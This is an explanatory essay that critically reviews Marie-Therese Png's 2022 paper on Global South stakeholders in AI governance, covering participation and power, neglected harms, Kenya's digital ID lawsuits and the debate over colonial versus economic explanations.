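# Marie-Therese Png on the roles of Global South stakeholders in AI governance

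## What did the paper set out to challenge?

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the early rules came from rich countries. As this became clear, several international bodies began inviting governments, researchers and activists from poorer countries into their discussions. Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined those invitations in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

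Png treats what she calls "Inclusive AI governance" as the first step of a long institutional reform. She objects that a body can add Southern members while the same people still choose the topics, make the decisions and control the money. She found that the bodies of the time had not worked out how to take the later steps.

The paper is a 12-page synthesis with more than 150 references and no new data. Png compares writing on AI risk from governments, companies and institutions in Western Europe and North America with writing from scholars and activists aligned with poorer countries, looking for concerns that are prominent in the second group but hardly appear in the first. From these gaps she derives three roles for Global South participants (challenging exclusionary rules, interpreting harms and supplying other models of governance). She attributes the gaps partly to coloniality, the persistence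 of colonial inequalities after colonial rule.

Png's synthesis depends heavily on which writers she selects, and she gives no rule for selecting them. She does say that her Southern literature comes from "critical and decolonial-informed" writers. She also notes that Southern discussion of AI ranges from hopes of leapfrogging older stages of development to fears of a new data colonialism, but she gives the hopeful views little room. A trade minister who wants foreign data centres also speaks from the Global South, and would probably sound more like the rich countries' reports than like most of the people Png cites. Some of the difference between her two literatures therefore comes from her choice of writers.

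Png had first-hand knowledge of at least one of her targets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Marie-Therese Png*, she began her doctorate in October 2018 and has also been a Google DeepMind Scholar and a technology adviser in New York. There she led work on designing the UN Secretary-General's digital cooperation office, with a focus on low- and middle-income states. Her paper lists that office first among the bodies that practise inclusive governance.

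### South, North and China

Png uses "Global South" to mean roughly the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The term also covers marginalised groups inside rich countries. "Global North" means chiefly the governments, companies and institutions of Western Europe and North America.

Png acknowledges problems with both labels. They help people in different countries unite around shared aims, but they also hide large differences in political system, wealth and ideology that limit how far Southern countries can act together. She quotes the observation that there are "economic Souths in the geographic North and Norths in the geographic South".

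China doesn't fit neatly into either the Global North or the Global South. Its technology companies compete with the American giants, and its investment and standard-setting shape the dominant discussion. Some observers see its Digital Silk Road, a programme of building digital infrastructure abroad, as neocolonialism, while others see it as a workable alternative to Western domination. Png leaves that dispute open. But anyone who counts AI rules by region has to decide where China belongs, because a Chinese regulation classified as Southern raises the South's share as much as a Kenyan one does.

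### Inclusive governance before 2022

Besides the UN office, Png names five bodies:

- the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states;
- the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, which worked with Canada's International Development Research Centre;
- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture;
- the World Economic Forum;
- the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards.

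All of them wanted Southern voices in the making of global guidelines. Png objects that they worked under slogans such as "AI for Good" without defining the good, and that they rarely asked how the South had come to be excluded. She also cites Inga Ulnicane and colleagues, who observed that people who call for inclusive governance say little about how vested interests might capture it or how a more varied group would reach agreement.

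Nearly every state has a vote in UNESCO, but most Southern governments do not belong to the OECD, and the World Economic Forum and the IEEE are private organisations. A complaint about who decides is therefore stronger against some of these bodies than others, but Png does not distinguish between them.

Her main evidence of imbalance is a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of 84 documents that set out principles for ethical AI, sorted by the issuer's country. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together two fifths of the total. Another 19 came from the EU's institutions and member states. India and the United Arab Emirates had one each. No African or South American country had issued one independently, although some may have contributed to documents from international organisations. Jobin and colleagues warned that richer countries were shaping the debate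 in ways that neglected local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

The review counts each document equally, whoever wrote it, so a page of corporate principles counts as much as a national framework. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. The review therefore measures who was publishing about AI ethics in the late 2010s, not who had power over AI.

Png also reports that Europe and North America account for 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4%, citing AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, an online list kept by a research and advocacy group. Neither percentage appears in the inventory, and counting its entries doesn't give those figures either. The inventory lists ethics guidelines, many of them voluntary codes from companies and associations. Going by the country labels, roughly three quarters of the entries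 come from Europe or North America. The only African entry, a guide series by South Africa's Policy Action Network, is one of 167, or about 0.6%. The imbalance in the source is steeper than the one Png reports, so her argument still holds, but the 58% and 1.4% are not reliable measurements of AI policy.

Most of these documents were unenforceable. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), written for the same organisation, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160. A country missing from a list of such documents has therefore lost less than one left out of a trade agreement.

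Both counts are now out of date. AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020 and keeps it as an archive. *Governance Gaps* (2025), a later and broader count by Brazil's Igarapé Institute, covers 734 policy initiatives and puts the Southern share at 20% for 2017 and 38% for 2024. It includes China in the South, and sub-Saharan Africa still has only 15 of the 734 initiatives.

Png did not want such numbers to make the South look passive. She points to Nigeria's agency for robotics and AI research and to Rwanda's work on a national strategy. Drawing on historians of global governance, she also rejects the "convenient narrative" that Southern states have had little influence on international norms, which is especially inaccurate for the decades of decolonisation after the Second World War.

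### The paradox of participation

Png doubts that giving Global South stakeholders more seats in AI governance would be enough, and her reason comes from development studies. In 1999 Frances Cleaver published a critique of participatory aid projects, in which the intended beneficiaries help plan and run the work. As Png quotes her, Cleaver found "little evidence" that participation had, over the long term, materially improved the lives of the most vulnerable people or served as a strategy for social change. Png applies the point to AI. A committee can reach proportional representation, publish the figures and take credit for them while the harms that its new members came to discuss continue. This coexistence of inclusion and harm is the paradox of participation.

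To judge whether inclusion is real, Png adapts a criterion from the philosopher Nancy Fraser's *Reframing Justice* (2005). The criterion is who allocates resources, sets the agenda and makes the decisions. If the same parties keep all of these powers, the structure has not changed, even if new members have joined.

The OECD's principles on AI show how the test works. Forty-two countries adopted them in 2019, and according to ICTworks' *AI Governance in Africa* (2024), none was African. The G20 countries adopted their own AI principles the same year, and the British innovation foundation Nesta noted in its *AI governance map v.2.0* that the OECD text had "strongly influenced" them. India, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 but not the OECD, so they had seats when the G20 principles were adopted but much less say over the agenda, because the substance had largely taken shape in the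 OECD.

Png then suggests why institutions might be content with this. *Gatopardismo*, a term she takes from the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, is the strategy of calling for revolutionary change while altering existing power only on the surface. The word goes back to Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*, in which a young aristocrat remarks that everything must change if things are to stay as they are. The scholarship is thin here, as Png's reference for the definition links to Wiktionary. *Gatopardismo* is also a more serious charge than Cleaver's. Cleaver was writing about results, which can be poor despite honest effort, but *gatopardismo* implies a strategy, and Png shows no case of one of her six bodies pursuing it. Elsewhere in the paper she calls the wish to include "perhaps genuine". Her argument is stronger without the charge of bad faith, which it does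 not need.

Chan, Okolo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the industry itself a year before Png, in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021). They examined how companies were including the Global South in datasets and research labs. People in poorer countries do help make datasets, but largely as labellers, who gain few technical skills and have no path to advancement. Workers for one labelling company, Samasource, earned around $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Chan and colleagues also cite a study of 62 AI labs run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, of which four were in Africa and none in South America. Although 68% of the labs were outside the United States, 68% of the staff worked inside it, so the number of sites makes the industry look more dispersed than it is.

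Png quotes this work and, like Chan and colleagues, wants power redistributed. Royer (2021) explains in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development (Research Summary)* that Chan and colleagues want Southern countries to build their own AI industries, with South Korea's policy of replacing imports with domestic production as a model. Png starts instead from the institutions that write the rules. The two plans depend on each other, because a country with no domestic industry has little to bargain with in a standards meeting, and rules written elsewhere can make such an industry harder to build.

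### Does inclusion fail, or can it fail?

Png claims only that proportional inclusion "can certainly exist while structural harms persist", which a single example would prove. Cleaver's finding, as quoted, is that good evidence for participation is lacking, not that participation doesn't work. The figures in Chan and colleagues show inclusion and inequality side by side, but not what would have happened with less inclusion. Png also cites programmes in Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States, including participatory budgeting and police reform, in which citizens with direct access to state institutions made officials more accountable. The paradox therefore shows that having a seat is not evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that inclusion fails, and it leaves open why inclusion brings influence in some cases and not in others.

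Later research from a very different setting helps with that question. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents on three uses of AI or surveillance technology by American local governments. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county wrote that it had made community engagement a priority and held six meetings on the project, but the "stakeholders" it named were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The documents never mention the scored families as participants. In Detroit, residents spoke against police facial recognition at council hearings, and the council extended the contract anyway. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies record input that fits their forms, such as attendance or worries about data security, but lose the demand not to use the system at all, which would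 bind them most.

Oakland, in California, did better. Its city council may approve a surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the result to four conditions:

- the power to refuse was in the law before any consultation began;
- the overseers were legally independent of the police;
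- the burden of proof lay on the agency;
- the agency had to report every year.

Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested. In Fraser's terms, Oakland gave the commission a fixed role in the decision but too few resources.

Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often participation fails, though a survey they cite of more than 80 papers does suggest that most participatory AI projects only consult people. All their cases are American, with organised campaigners and public records, and they say their findings are untested in other political systems. Applying those findings to Png's subject is an even bigger step, because a Southern delegate to the OECD or the World Economic Forum has neither a city ordinance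 like the one that gave Oakland's commission its authority nor a court like the one the commission's supporters could turn to when officials ignored it.

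## Which harms does it say are missing, and what roles does it propose?

Png's complaint about who sets the agenda matters more because the agenda is incomplete. According to Png, the main international discussion of AI covers biased or unexplainable systems, damage to democracy, autonomous weapons and runaway AI. Writers aligned with the Global South add four concerns that it mostly leaves out: dependence on foreign infrastructure and rules, the extraction of data and minerals, the testing of unfinished systems on poorly protected people, and badly paid data work.

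### The four neglected concerns

A country that owns little digital infrastructure pays others to use theirs and has little say over the terms. Png reports that non-African telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, land fibre and data centres. Many African countries have no national data centre, so sensitive records about their people are stored abroad, for example in Ireland.

Her most precise evidence concerns the points where networks connect. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple keep copies of their content on servers in data centres around the world. Alwadi, Rosa and Hauge explain in *Big Tech's Dominance and Transnational Infrastructure* that an internet provider that can connect directly to those servers exchanges traffic without paying for it. A provider that can't must pay a larger carrier to fetch the content, often from another country, which affects what its customers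 pay.

Png cites a finding that more than twice as many Southern as Northern countries have no such connection point, but the South also has more countries, so rates are more informative. In Rosa and Hauge (2021), *GAFA's information infrastructure distribution*, about 38% of Northern countries had a public connection point to at least one of the four companies, compared with 16% of Southern ones. Africa had 27 points for 1.2 billion people, and North America had 209 for 579 million. Income per head explained the pattern better than population did, which suggests that the companies favored richer markets.

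These figures cover only public connection points. The companies also make private deals, typically with a country's leading provider, so a country without a public point may still have a fast link. Alwadi and colleagues point out that smaller providers depend on the public points, so some of the disadvantage is between firms within the South. Connections have also changed since the data was collected. The website tech.africa lists ten African countries where Meta, Facebook's parent company, now connects directly with local networks, including Angola, which had no public point in the earlier data. All of this evidence concerns the delivery of web content, which is only loosely related to AI. It shows how a foreign company's choice of location can raise costs for Southern businesses, but not who controls the chips and models.

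Png offers less evidence on standards and patents. Southern countries often adopt technical standards from European and international bodies, and she worries that this concentrates power among Western and Chinese companies and governments. Patents hinder the usual remedy, transferring technology from North to South, because licence fees make it expensive to adapt an invention to local conditions. Png names no AI project that a patent stopped. She suggests building up regional patent offices through cooperation between Southern countries.

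"Extraction" covers two rather different processes. With data, a company introduces as many apps and services as it can in a poorer country, collects data on what people do on them and earns the revenue elsewhere, which makes it harder for local data businesses to grow. With minerals, mining for hardware damages nearby land and water, and Png also links it to violence against Indigenous communities. Unlike ore, data can be copied without taking it from anyone, so the complaint about data is about control and income. A tax or an access rule could address that complaint but would not repair the environmental damage from mining.

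AI's share is also hard to isolate in Png's argument about minerals. She quotes a European Parliament study on the harm from mining nickel, cobalt and graphite, but the passage is about lithium-ion batteries, which it describes as common in electric cars and smartphones. The passage's only claim about AI is that it will probably add to the demand. Png concedes that mainstream work already counted the energy used to train models, but thinks it still neglected water use, electronic waste and the supply chain behind the machines.

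Png objects that companies test early versions of their systems where people are vulnerable or data law is weak, because the same trials would be illegal at home. She gives two examples, both from an earlier paper that she co-wrote, and neither fits well. The first is that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. The firm worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016, which was after Kenya's 2013 election and Nigeria's 2015 election but before Kenya's 2017 election. Even where the African work came first, that doesn't make it a trial. The second example is the New Orleans police's use of predictive policing software from the American company Palantir. This counts as a Southern case only because Png extends the term to marginalised people in rich countries. Since both the company and the city are American,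 it can't illustrate a company going abroad to escape its own country's law.

Png also describes the opposite problem, in which systems trained on North American traffic or health data may fail in Central America, Africa or Asia because the data contain too little information about the people there. A country can have both problems, but the remedies conflict, since a system that fits local people needs more of their data and some testing among them. Whether a trial is acceptable or exploitative would then depend on whether those people consent, have legal protection and share in the benefit.

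The last concern is the workers who label images and text so that models can learn from them. Clients hire them through intermediary platforms, often in countries chosen for low wages. Workers have little recourse if an employer withholds pay where labour law is weak. Png cites a 2013 paper about Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and a newspaper report on cheap labelling in China. She gives no wage figures, although Chan and colleagues' figure of around $8 a day at Samasource would have helped her case. Her more original point is that these workers know where the system hurts people, but official governance bodies class them as unskilled and invite experts instead. She suggests bringing their knowledge into governance through unions, worker coalitions and the research project Fairwork.

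### The three roles

Png derives three roles from these gaps. She insists that institutions work out the details with Southern governments, civil society, companies and universities, so the roles describe broad functions rather than a full system of rules.

One role is to challenge rules that exclude people. Southern governments have long done this in trade talks, patent law and technology purchasing. Citizens' groups do it by reverse-engineering statistical models, campaigning for moratoriums on facial recognition, and suing.

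Another proposed role for Global South stakeholders is to define harms from experience. Png argues that global bodies tend to treat one region's idea of harm as universal. In South Africa, for instance, a government smart identity card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid state used to segregate them by race. A risk assessment limited to data leaks would miss this. She therefore favours regulatory standards that are comparable across countries, rather than a single universal standard.

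The remaining role is to provide alternative ways of governing. Here Png draws on Stefania Milan, a scholar of social movements, who classifies activism by whether it works inside, outside or beyond the institutions that hold power.

Inside governance bodies, Png proposes co-governance, in which affected groups share decisions instead of only being consulted. She combines this with democratic accountability, because no elected leaders, parliament or independent court oversee global regulatory bodies. Civil society groups can partly make up for this by monitoring policy, publicising what officials do and pressing for redress. AI initiatives often ask these groups to do such work unpaid, and Png wants it to be funded.

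Png suggests that Southern states can agree on positions among themselves before they negotiate with richer ones. Her models are the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which grew out of the Cold War and decolonisation. She writes that such coalitions represent two thirds of UN members. In 2020 the scholar Ulises Mejias proposed a similar Non-Aligned Technology Movement. *Informational Sovereignty at Risk* (2026) describes a discouraging precedent. In the 1980s the Non-Aligned Movement argued that leaving the information sector to the market would produce monopolies and new forms of colonial dependence. UNESCO gave that argument a forum, but the United States and the United Kingdom left UNESCO for unrelated reasons, and the forum was crippled when they withdrew their funding.

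Png also treats projects outside the institutions, which don't wait for official permission, as possible blueprints. Examples include data that local communities collect and own, free software, counter-surveillance and refusing to use a system at all. She offers little evidence that any of these has governed AI on a large scale, and people can only refuse a system if they can manage without it.

### Southern states as authors of norms

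Png supports the realism of her proposal by pointing out that Southern governments have helped shape global rules as well as reacting to them. She cites a collection on the neglected Southern sources of global norms, edited by Eric Helleiner, a Canadian political economist. His main case is the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and which most histories treat as an Anglo-American affair.

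*International Policy Coordination for Development* (Helleiner, 2015) shows that 32 of the 44 delegations came from poorer regions, 19 of them from Latin America, and that every country had one vote. Even without the four from eastern Europe, the poorer regions had a majority. Their delegates changed the text, although John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, had complained beforehand that many of the smaller and poorer countries would "merely encumber the ground". Mexico led a successful push for wording that gave development loans equitable consideration alongside loans for post-war reconstruction. Latin American delegates helped secure a clause that let the Fund relax its lending limits for countries with unstable export earnings. India failed to get the Fund to commit to helping underdeveloped economies use their resources, partly because Brazil opposed it.

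Whether this amounts to originating norms is less clear, because Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wrote the American drafts and the Southern delegations mostly amended them, although White was drawing on years of work with Latin American governments. Other cases are clearer examples of Southern actors originating norms. In 1919 the Chinese leader Sun Yat-sen proposed an international body to channel foreign capital into China's development. *Sun Yat-sen as a Pioneer of International Development* (Helleiner 2018) counts this among the first plans of its kind. Latin American states adopted a declaration of human rights eight months before the UN's Universal Declaration of 1948, as Sikkink notes in *Latin American Countries as Norm Protagonists*. *Norms from the periphery* (2018) credits developing countries with the principle that all states share responsibility for the environment, but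 not equally.

So Southern states can write norms, but keeping them in force has been harder. After Franklin Roosevelt died in 1945, officials close to New York's bankers gained influence over American policy, and the new Bank was at first reluctant to make large development loans. The development aims that poorer countries had won on paper faded within a few years because the United States, which had the money, had changed its policy. Christy Thornton, who wrote a history of Mexico's part in global economic governance, adds that Mexican officials often met derision and open hostility when they asked to take part in decisions.

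### Kenya's digital identity system

Png's example of a challenge from below is a lawsuit against a government in the Global South. She describes it in one sentence and doesn't mention the outcome, though the first judgment came more than two years before her paper.

A Kenyan law that took effect in January 2019 created a single database of personal information on every citizen and registered foreigner, each with a number called the Huduma Namba. It allowed the state to collect fingerprints, iris patterns, voice recordings, DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, sued along with the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights.

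The Nubians based their interpretation of the harm on experience. Registration required existing state documents, and officials already demanded extra proof of nationality from people in marginalised areas. If public services then required the new number, anyone without papers would lose those services too. The Nubians feared becoming "legally invisible", a phrase from The Conversation's *Why Kenya's digital ID roll-out must face up to data protection risks*.

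Their technical evidence came from India, in a case of South-South solidarity between campaigners rather than states. Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security expert who had given evidence against India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, testified that the Kenyan design was similar and had the same flaw. The software compares a new fingerprint with the stored ones and declares a match when the similarity is above a set threshold. If officials set the threshold high, a person whose fingerprints have changed with age can register twice, and if they set it low, the system rejects some first-time applicants as duplicates.

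The High Court of Kenya, in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), gave the challengers part of what they wanted. It struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates, and allowed the rest of the system to go ahead only after the state had enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework. But the judges found no proof of discrimination against Nubians. They accepted that people without papers or with poor fingerprints might be shut out, but held that this did not make the system unconstitutional. They also found that the public had enough opportunity to comment on the law.

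The government soon announced that it had begun issuing numbers and cards, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*, and the Nubian community appealed. Muthoni (2020) reported in *Huduma Namba war lands in Appeals Court* that the community's lawyer faulted the judges for leaving the design alone. A different challenge succeeded in October 2021, when the High Court quashed the card rollout in *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021) because the state had not first assessed the risks to personal data. The court ordered the state to do so. By then officials had issued more than 10 million cards and spent about $90 million, as Biometric Update reported in *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*.

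The court halted a successor, Maisha Namba, in December 2023 after the Nubian Rights Forum and other groups sued again over a missing assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. When a judge let card printing resume two months later, 600,000 applications for new or replacement cards were waiting, according to the same site's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. Some of the people the lawsuit was meant to protect were presumably among the applicants. Another halt followed in July 2024, but the court set it aside within weeks while a constitutional suit continued, as *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on* reported.

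The case fits Png's role of challenging well, since the groups delayed two national programmes and got the most intrusive data removed from one. It only partly fits her idea of defining harms, because the court acted on privacy, which it could measure against a statute, but did little about exclusion, the Nubians' central fear. Later events suggest that this fear was reasonable. In January 2025 another Kenyan court ruled in favour of thousands of citizens whom official records wrongly listed as refugees. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes how the error had denied these Kenyan Somalis access to education, work and passports. There was no co-governance, because no order gave the affected communities a share in designing or running the system.

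### Who speaks, who votes and who knows the remedy

The Kenyan case also exposes a difficulty in Png's proposal, because Kenya's seat at an international meeting would have gone to the government that built the database. Png acknowledges that the aims of governments and citizens "often diverge", uses this lawsuit as her example, and says the tension needs strategic attention. She also admits that coalitions such as the Group of 77 are led by states and have the same problem. But she gives no rule for whose account should count when a government and its citizens disagree.

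Png's proposal does not require a single spokesperson. A government can challenge an unfair patent rule in Geneva while its citizens challenge that government in Nairobi, and both would be doing what she asks. Kenyan groups have continued to bring such challenges. In July 2026 the High Court struck down a law that let a state committee block websites and apps, a ruling welcomed in ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). This works in Kenya because a court can decide between the two sides, but global AI bodies mostly have no equivalent. Preferring civil society over the state would not be enough either, because five organisations, including a child welfare society and a group for victims of terrorism, joined the government's side in the Huduma Namba case. One existing model is the International Labour Organization, where each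 country's government, employers and workers send separate delegates who vote independently. That model determines who may vote, but not who may claim to represent a people like the Nubians.

Png also leaves out voting rules and budgets, even though she defines real inclusion by who controls decisions and resources. The omission matters because small differences in design can decide the result. Poorer countries had equal votes at the Bretton Woods conference, but the IMF and World Bank it created weight votes largely by financial contribution. Png would answer that a finished blueprint from Oxford would repeat the fault she is criticising, and that Southern participants must help write the rules. That position is consistent, and it explains why she lists finding "mechanisms and protocols" as future work. It also means that an institution could call almost any arrangement co-governance without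 contradicting the paper. Later writers have tried to be more concrete. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) offers a roadmap with legal, institutional and measurable criteria for turning Southern claims of justice into AI capacity.

Her boldest claim is that people "at the sites of harm" are the ones who "practically understand required solutions". The sources she cites alongside it mostly support a narrower claim, that people far from a risk describe it badly. People who know how a system harms them may not know how to fix it. The Nubian witnesses could explain what happens to a person without papers, but they needed an Indian engineer to explain matching thresholds, and the remedy that worked in 2021 was a lawyer's argument about a missing assessment. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that affected people can tell whether a remedy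 has worked. A data protection assessment could satisfy every requirement of Kenyan law and still leave a Nubian applicant without an identity card, and the applicant would know this before anyone else did.

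## Does its colonial explanation hold, and how have other researchers received it?

Png argues that colonial history partly explains why Northern and Southern writers list different AI risks. Coloniality, the concept she relies on, covers law, trade and judgements about whose knowledge counts. She leaves some of the mechanism implicit, but people who write AI policy in Europe and North America seem to take patent law, cable ownership and trade terms as given because they work in institutions that this history favoured, so they look for risks in the software. On this reading, people whom the same institutions disadvantaged see the institutions themselves as a source of risk.

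Png's clearest example is law. She draws on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal scholars who argue that international law's basic concepts took shape under empire and still favour the states that ran empires. A global AI treaty would rest on that body of law. She adds that colonial rule shaped domestic law and record-keeping in former colonies. The Nubians in the Kenyan case would have illustrated this well, since Britain brought many of their ancestors from Sudan as colonial soldiers and left their legal status unsettled. Png also wants AI governance to include Hindu, Muslim, African and Chinese legal thought, but she doesn't name an AI rule that this would change.

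She also objects to the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the World Economic Forum popularised for AI and related technologies. It places AI in a line of progress that starts with steam power. Png argues that the first industrial revolution relied on labour, knowledge and raw materials taken from European colonies, and that people who use the phrase leave this out. She doesn't enter economic historians' debate about how much the colonies contributed to industrialisation, but her point about the present doesn't depend on the answer. She quotes a forecast that AI would add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, but that total doesn't show who would get the money.

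Png expects those already ahead to gain the most, because early movers in trade and infrastructure keep their advantage. This is plausible, but a company that enters a market first can keep its lead however it got there first, so colonial history explains at most who moved first.

### The idea's source

The framework comes from *Decolonial AI* (2020) by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. They borrow a model in which a metropole, the centre of power, sets terms for a periphery. They name five "sites of coloniality" in AI: automated decision systems, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, national AI policy, and AI projects for international development.

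A site qualifies if it shows structural inequalities that "can be contextualised historically as colonial continuities". This is a very weak test, because almost any inequality between a rich country and a former colony fits that description. For example, Mohamed and colleagues treat the number of data labellers in former colonies as partial evidence of a colonial pattern, but a company looking only for low wages would hire in many of the same places. They attribute Cambridge Analytica's choice of Kenya and Nigeria to weak data protection law.

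Their account of policy is better, because it shows governments objecting. India, Indonesia and South Africa took part in the 2019 G20 summit but refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows that they felt did not represent their interests.

Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge the theory's limits. They warn that the metropole model can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest", and that writers who tell grand stories of injustice may end up speaking for the oppressed. They also suggest that technology companies are metropoles and ordinary consumers are their periphery. This would place even a shopper in California in the periphery, and the concept would lose most of its connection with colonialism.

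### Colonial history or money?

A country may have little say over AI because it has a small market, little capital, few trained researchers or a weak state. These explanations are simpler than coloniality and often fit the data. In Rosa and Hauge's figures on network connection points, for instance, income per head explained the pattern better than population did.

China is the hardest case for a colonial explanation. Foreign powers forced open its ports in the nineteenth century and exempted their own citizens from its courts, and Japan later occupied much of the country. Yet China ranked second to the United States in the 2023 Global AI Index, which Abungu, Malonza and Adan quote in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). Png mentions the history of invasion and also counts Chinese institutions among those with too much authority to define AI harms, but she doesn't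 explain how China moved from one position to the other. A huge home market, public investment and a large supply of engineers explain China's rise more directly.

A defender could answer that no foreign power ruled the whole of China, so it kept a state able to protect its own companies, while Britain ruled India. The comparison is weak evidence, because China is also far richer than India. Singapore, another former British colony, came third in the same index. Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only about five years, is poorer than Kenya, which Britain ruled for decades. If defenders attribute every country's failure to colonialism and every success to escaping it, no country could count as evidence against the theory.

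The best reply is that coloniality explains representation in international institutions better than wealth does. Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa sent the only African delegations to the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. Ethiopia and Liberia were very poor, but they were independent. Kenya and Nigeria were absent because they were colonies, and greater wealth would not have given them delegations. The colonial account predicts this pattern of attendance, while the economic accounts do not.

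The reply is weaker for the bodies that wrote early AI principles. The OECD has admitted several former colonies, including South Korea, Mexico and Chile, so colonial history alone doesn't keep a country out. Colonial history affects AI rules mostly through older institutions and through the trade and patent law that the rules' drafters take for granted. Even there, self-interest is a rival explanation, since countries that earn money from patents have a reason to keep them off the agenda whether or not they ever had an empire.

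Coloniality explains what people perceive as harm better than national income does. Income can't explain, for example, why a South African identity card reminds people of apartheid. The theory also predicts that extra money or equipment won't change who has control if it comes on the same terms, and there is now some evidence on this.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 projects that tested AI systems for African languages, users or institutions. For each project, they asked who designed the tests and who controlled the computers, funding, data and access to models. Where Africans led the design but outsiders controlled the resources, the evaluators were at most partly independent. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and in both, Africans controlled the design and the resources. One of them, SAfriSenti, had no outside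 funding and used university hardware and some rented computing, so independence need not be expensive.

One project in the sample suggests that Africa's problem is not simply a lack of hardware. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a combined lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, so talent and state capacity remain part of the explanation.

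They then looked at three rounds of joint testing by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 round, Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institutes of Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Canada was in much the same position, as it contributed translation and analysis but has no documented model runs. Adan and colleagues conclude that national income doesn't fully explain who gets control. Colonial history doesn't either, since Singapore, a former colony, led and Canada, a rich G7 country, did not. The records can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger part. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that whoever owns the testing platform tends to keep control of the test.

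Twelve projects is a small sample. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between independence and control over resources is partly a matter of definition, because they define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests.

### Who cites the paper, and for what?

Later researchers have taken the phrase "paradox of participation" from Png's paper. Adan and colleagues use it for Southern participants who are formally included but have no say over resources or priorities. Png had used it for inclusion alongside continuing harm, and had taken from Nancy Fraser the question of who controls resources and agendas as a criterion for real reform. The newer version merges these two ideas. It is easier to study, because documents record who ran a test more reliably than whether anyone's life improved, but it leaves out whether lives improved, which was the concern of Png's source,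 Frances Cleaver.

*TWAILing AI Governance* (Mudeyi and Effoduh, 2025), a critique based on Third World Approaches to International Law, links to Png's paper several times but never discusses it by name. Mudeyi and Effoduh share her view that AI rules continue a colonial order, and they are more specific about the law involved. Bilateral investment treaties protect foreign companies from new laws that would reduce their profits, and Mudeyi and Effoduh argue that this restricts African governments that want to regulate data. They name no case in which a treaty stopped a data law, and their own examples include Nigeria's rule that certain data must stay in the country. Their main demand is that international law recognise data sovereignty, much as newly independent states once claimed control of their oil and minerals.

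Mudeyi and Effoduh also concede part of the economic explanation. They write that the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act come from boardrooms in Brussels, Washington and Beijing, and that the only Southern countries involved are economic powers. If economic power is enough to get a country included, it explains much of why other countries are not.

Other researchers have separately reached similar conclusions. Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 publications on AI ethics from 1960 to 2024, according to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices 'marginalised in AI Ethics'* (2025). Of the 50 leading institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East and North Africa had none. Safir and colleagues argue that Northern experts reinforce one another's standing by citing each other and working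 together.

The Asian figure is the most useful for Png's argument. At most two of the 50 institutions can be Chinese, although China is the second AI power, so its technical strength has not brought it comparable authority in AI ethics. A colonial account of knowledge would predict this result, but a dataset made up mostly of publications in English would produce the same one. The count also assigns people to their employers' countries, so a Kenyan researcher at Oxford adds to Britain's total.

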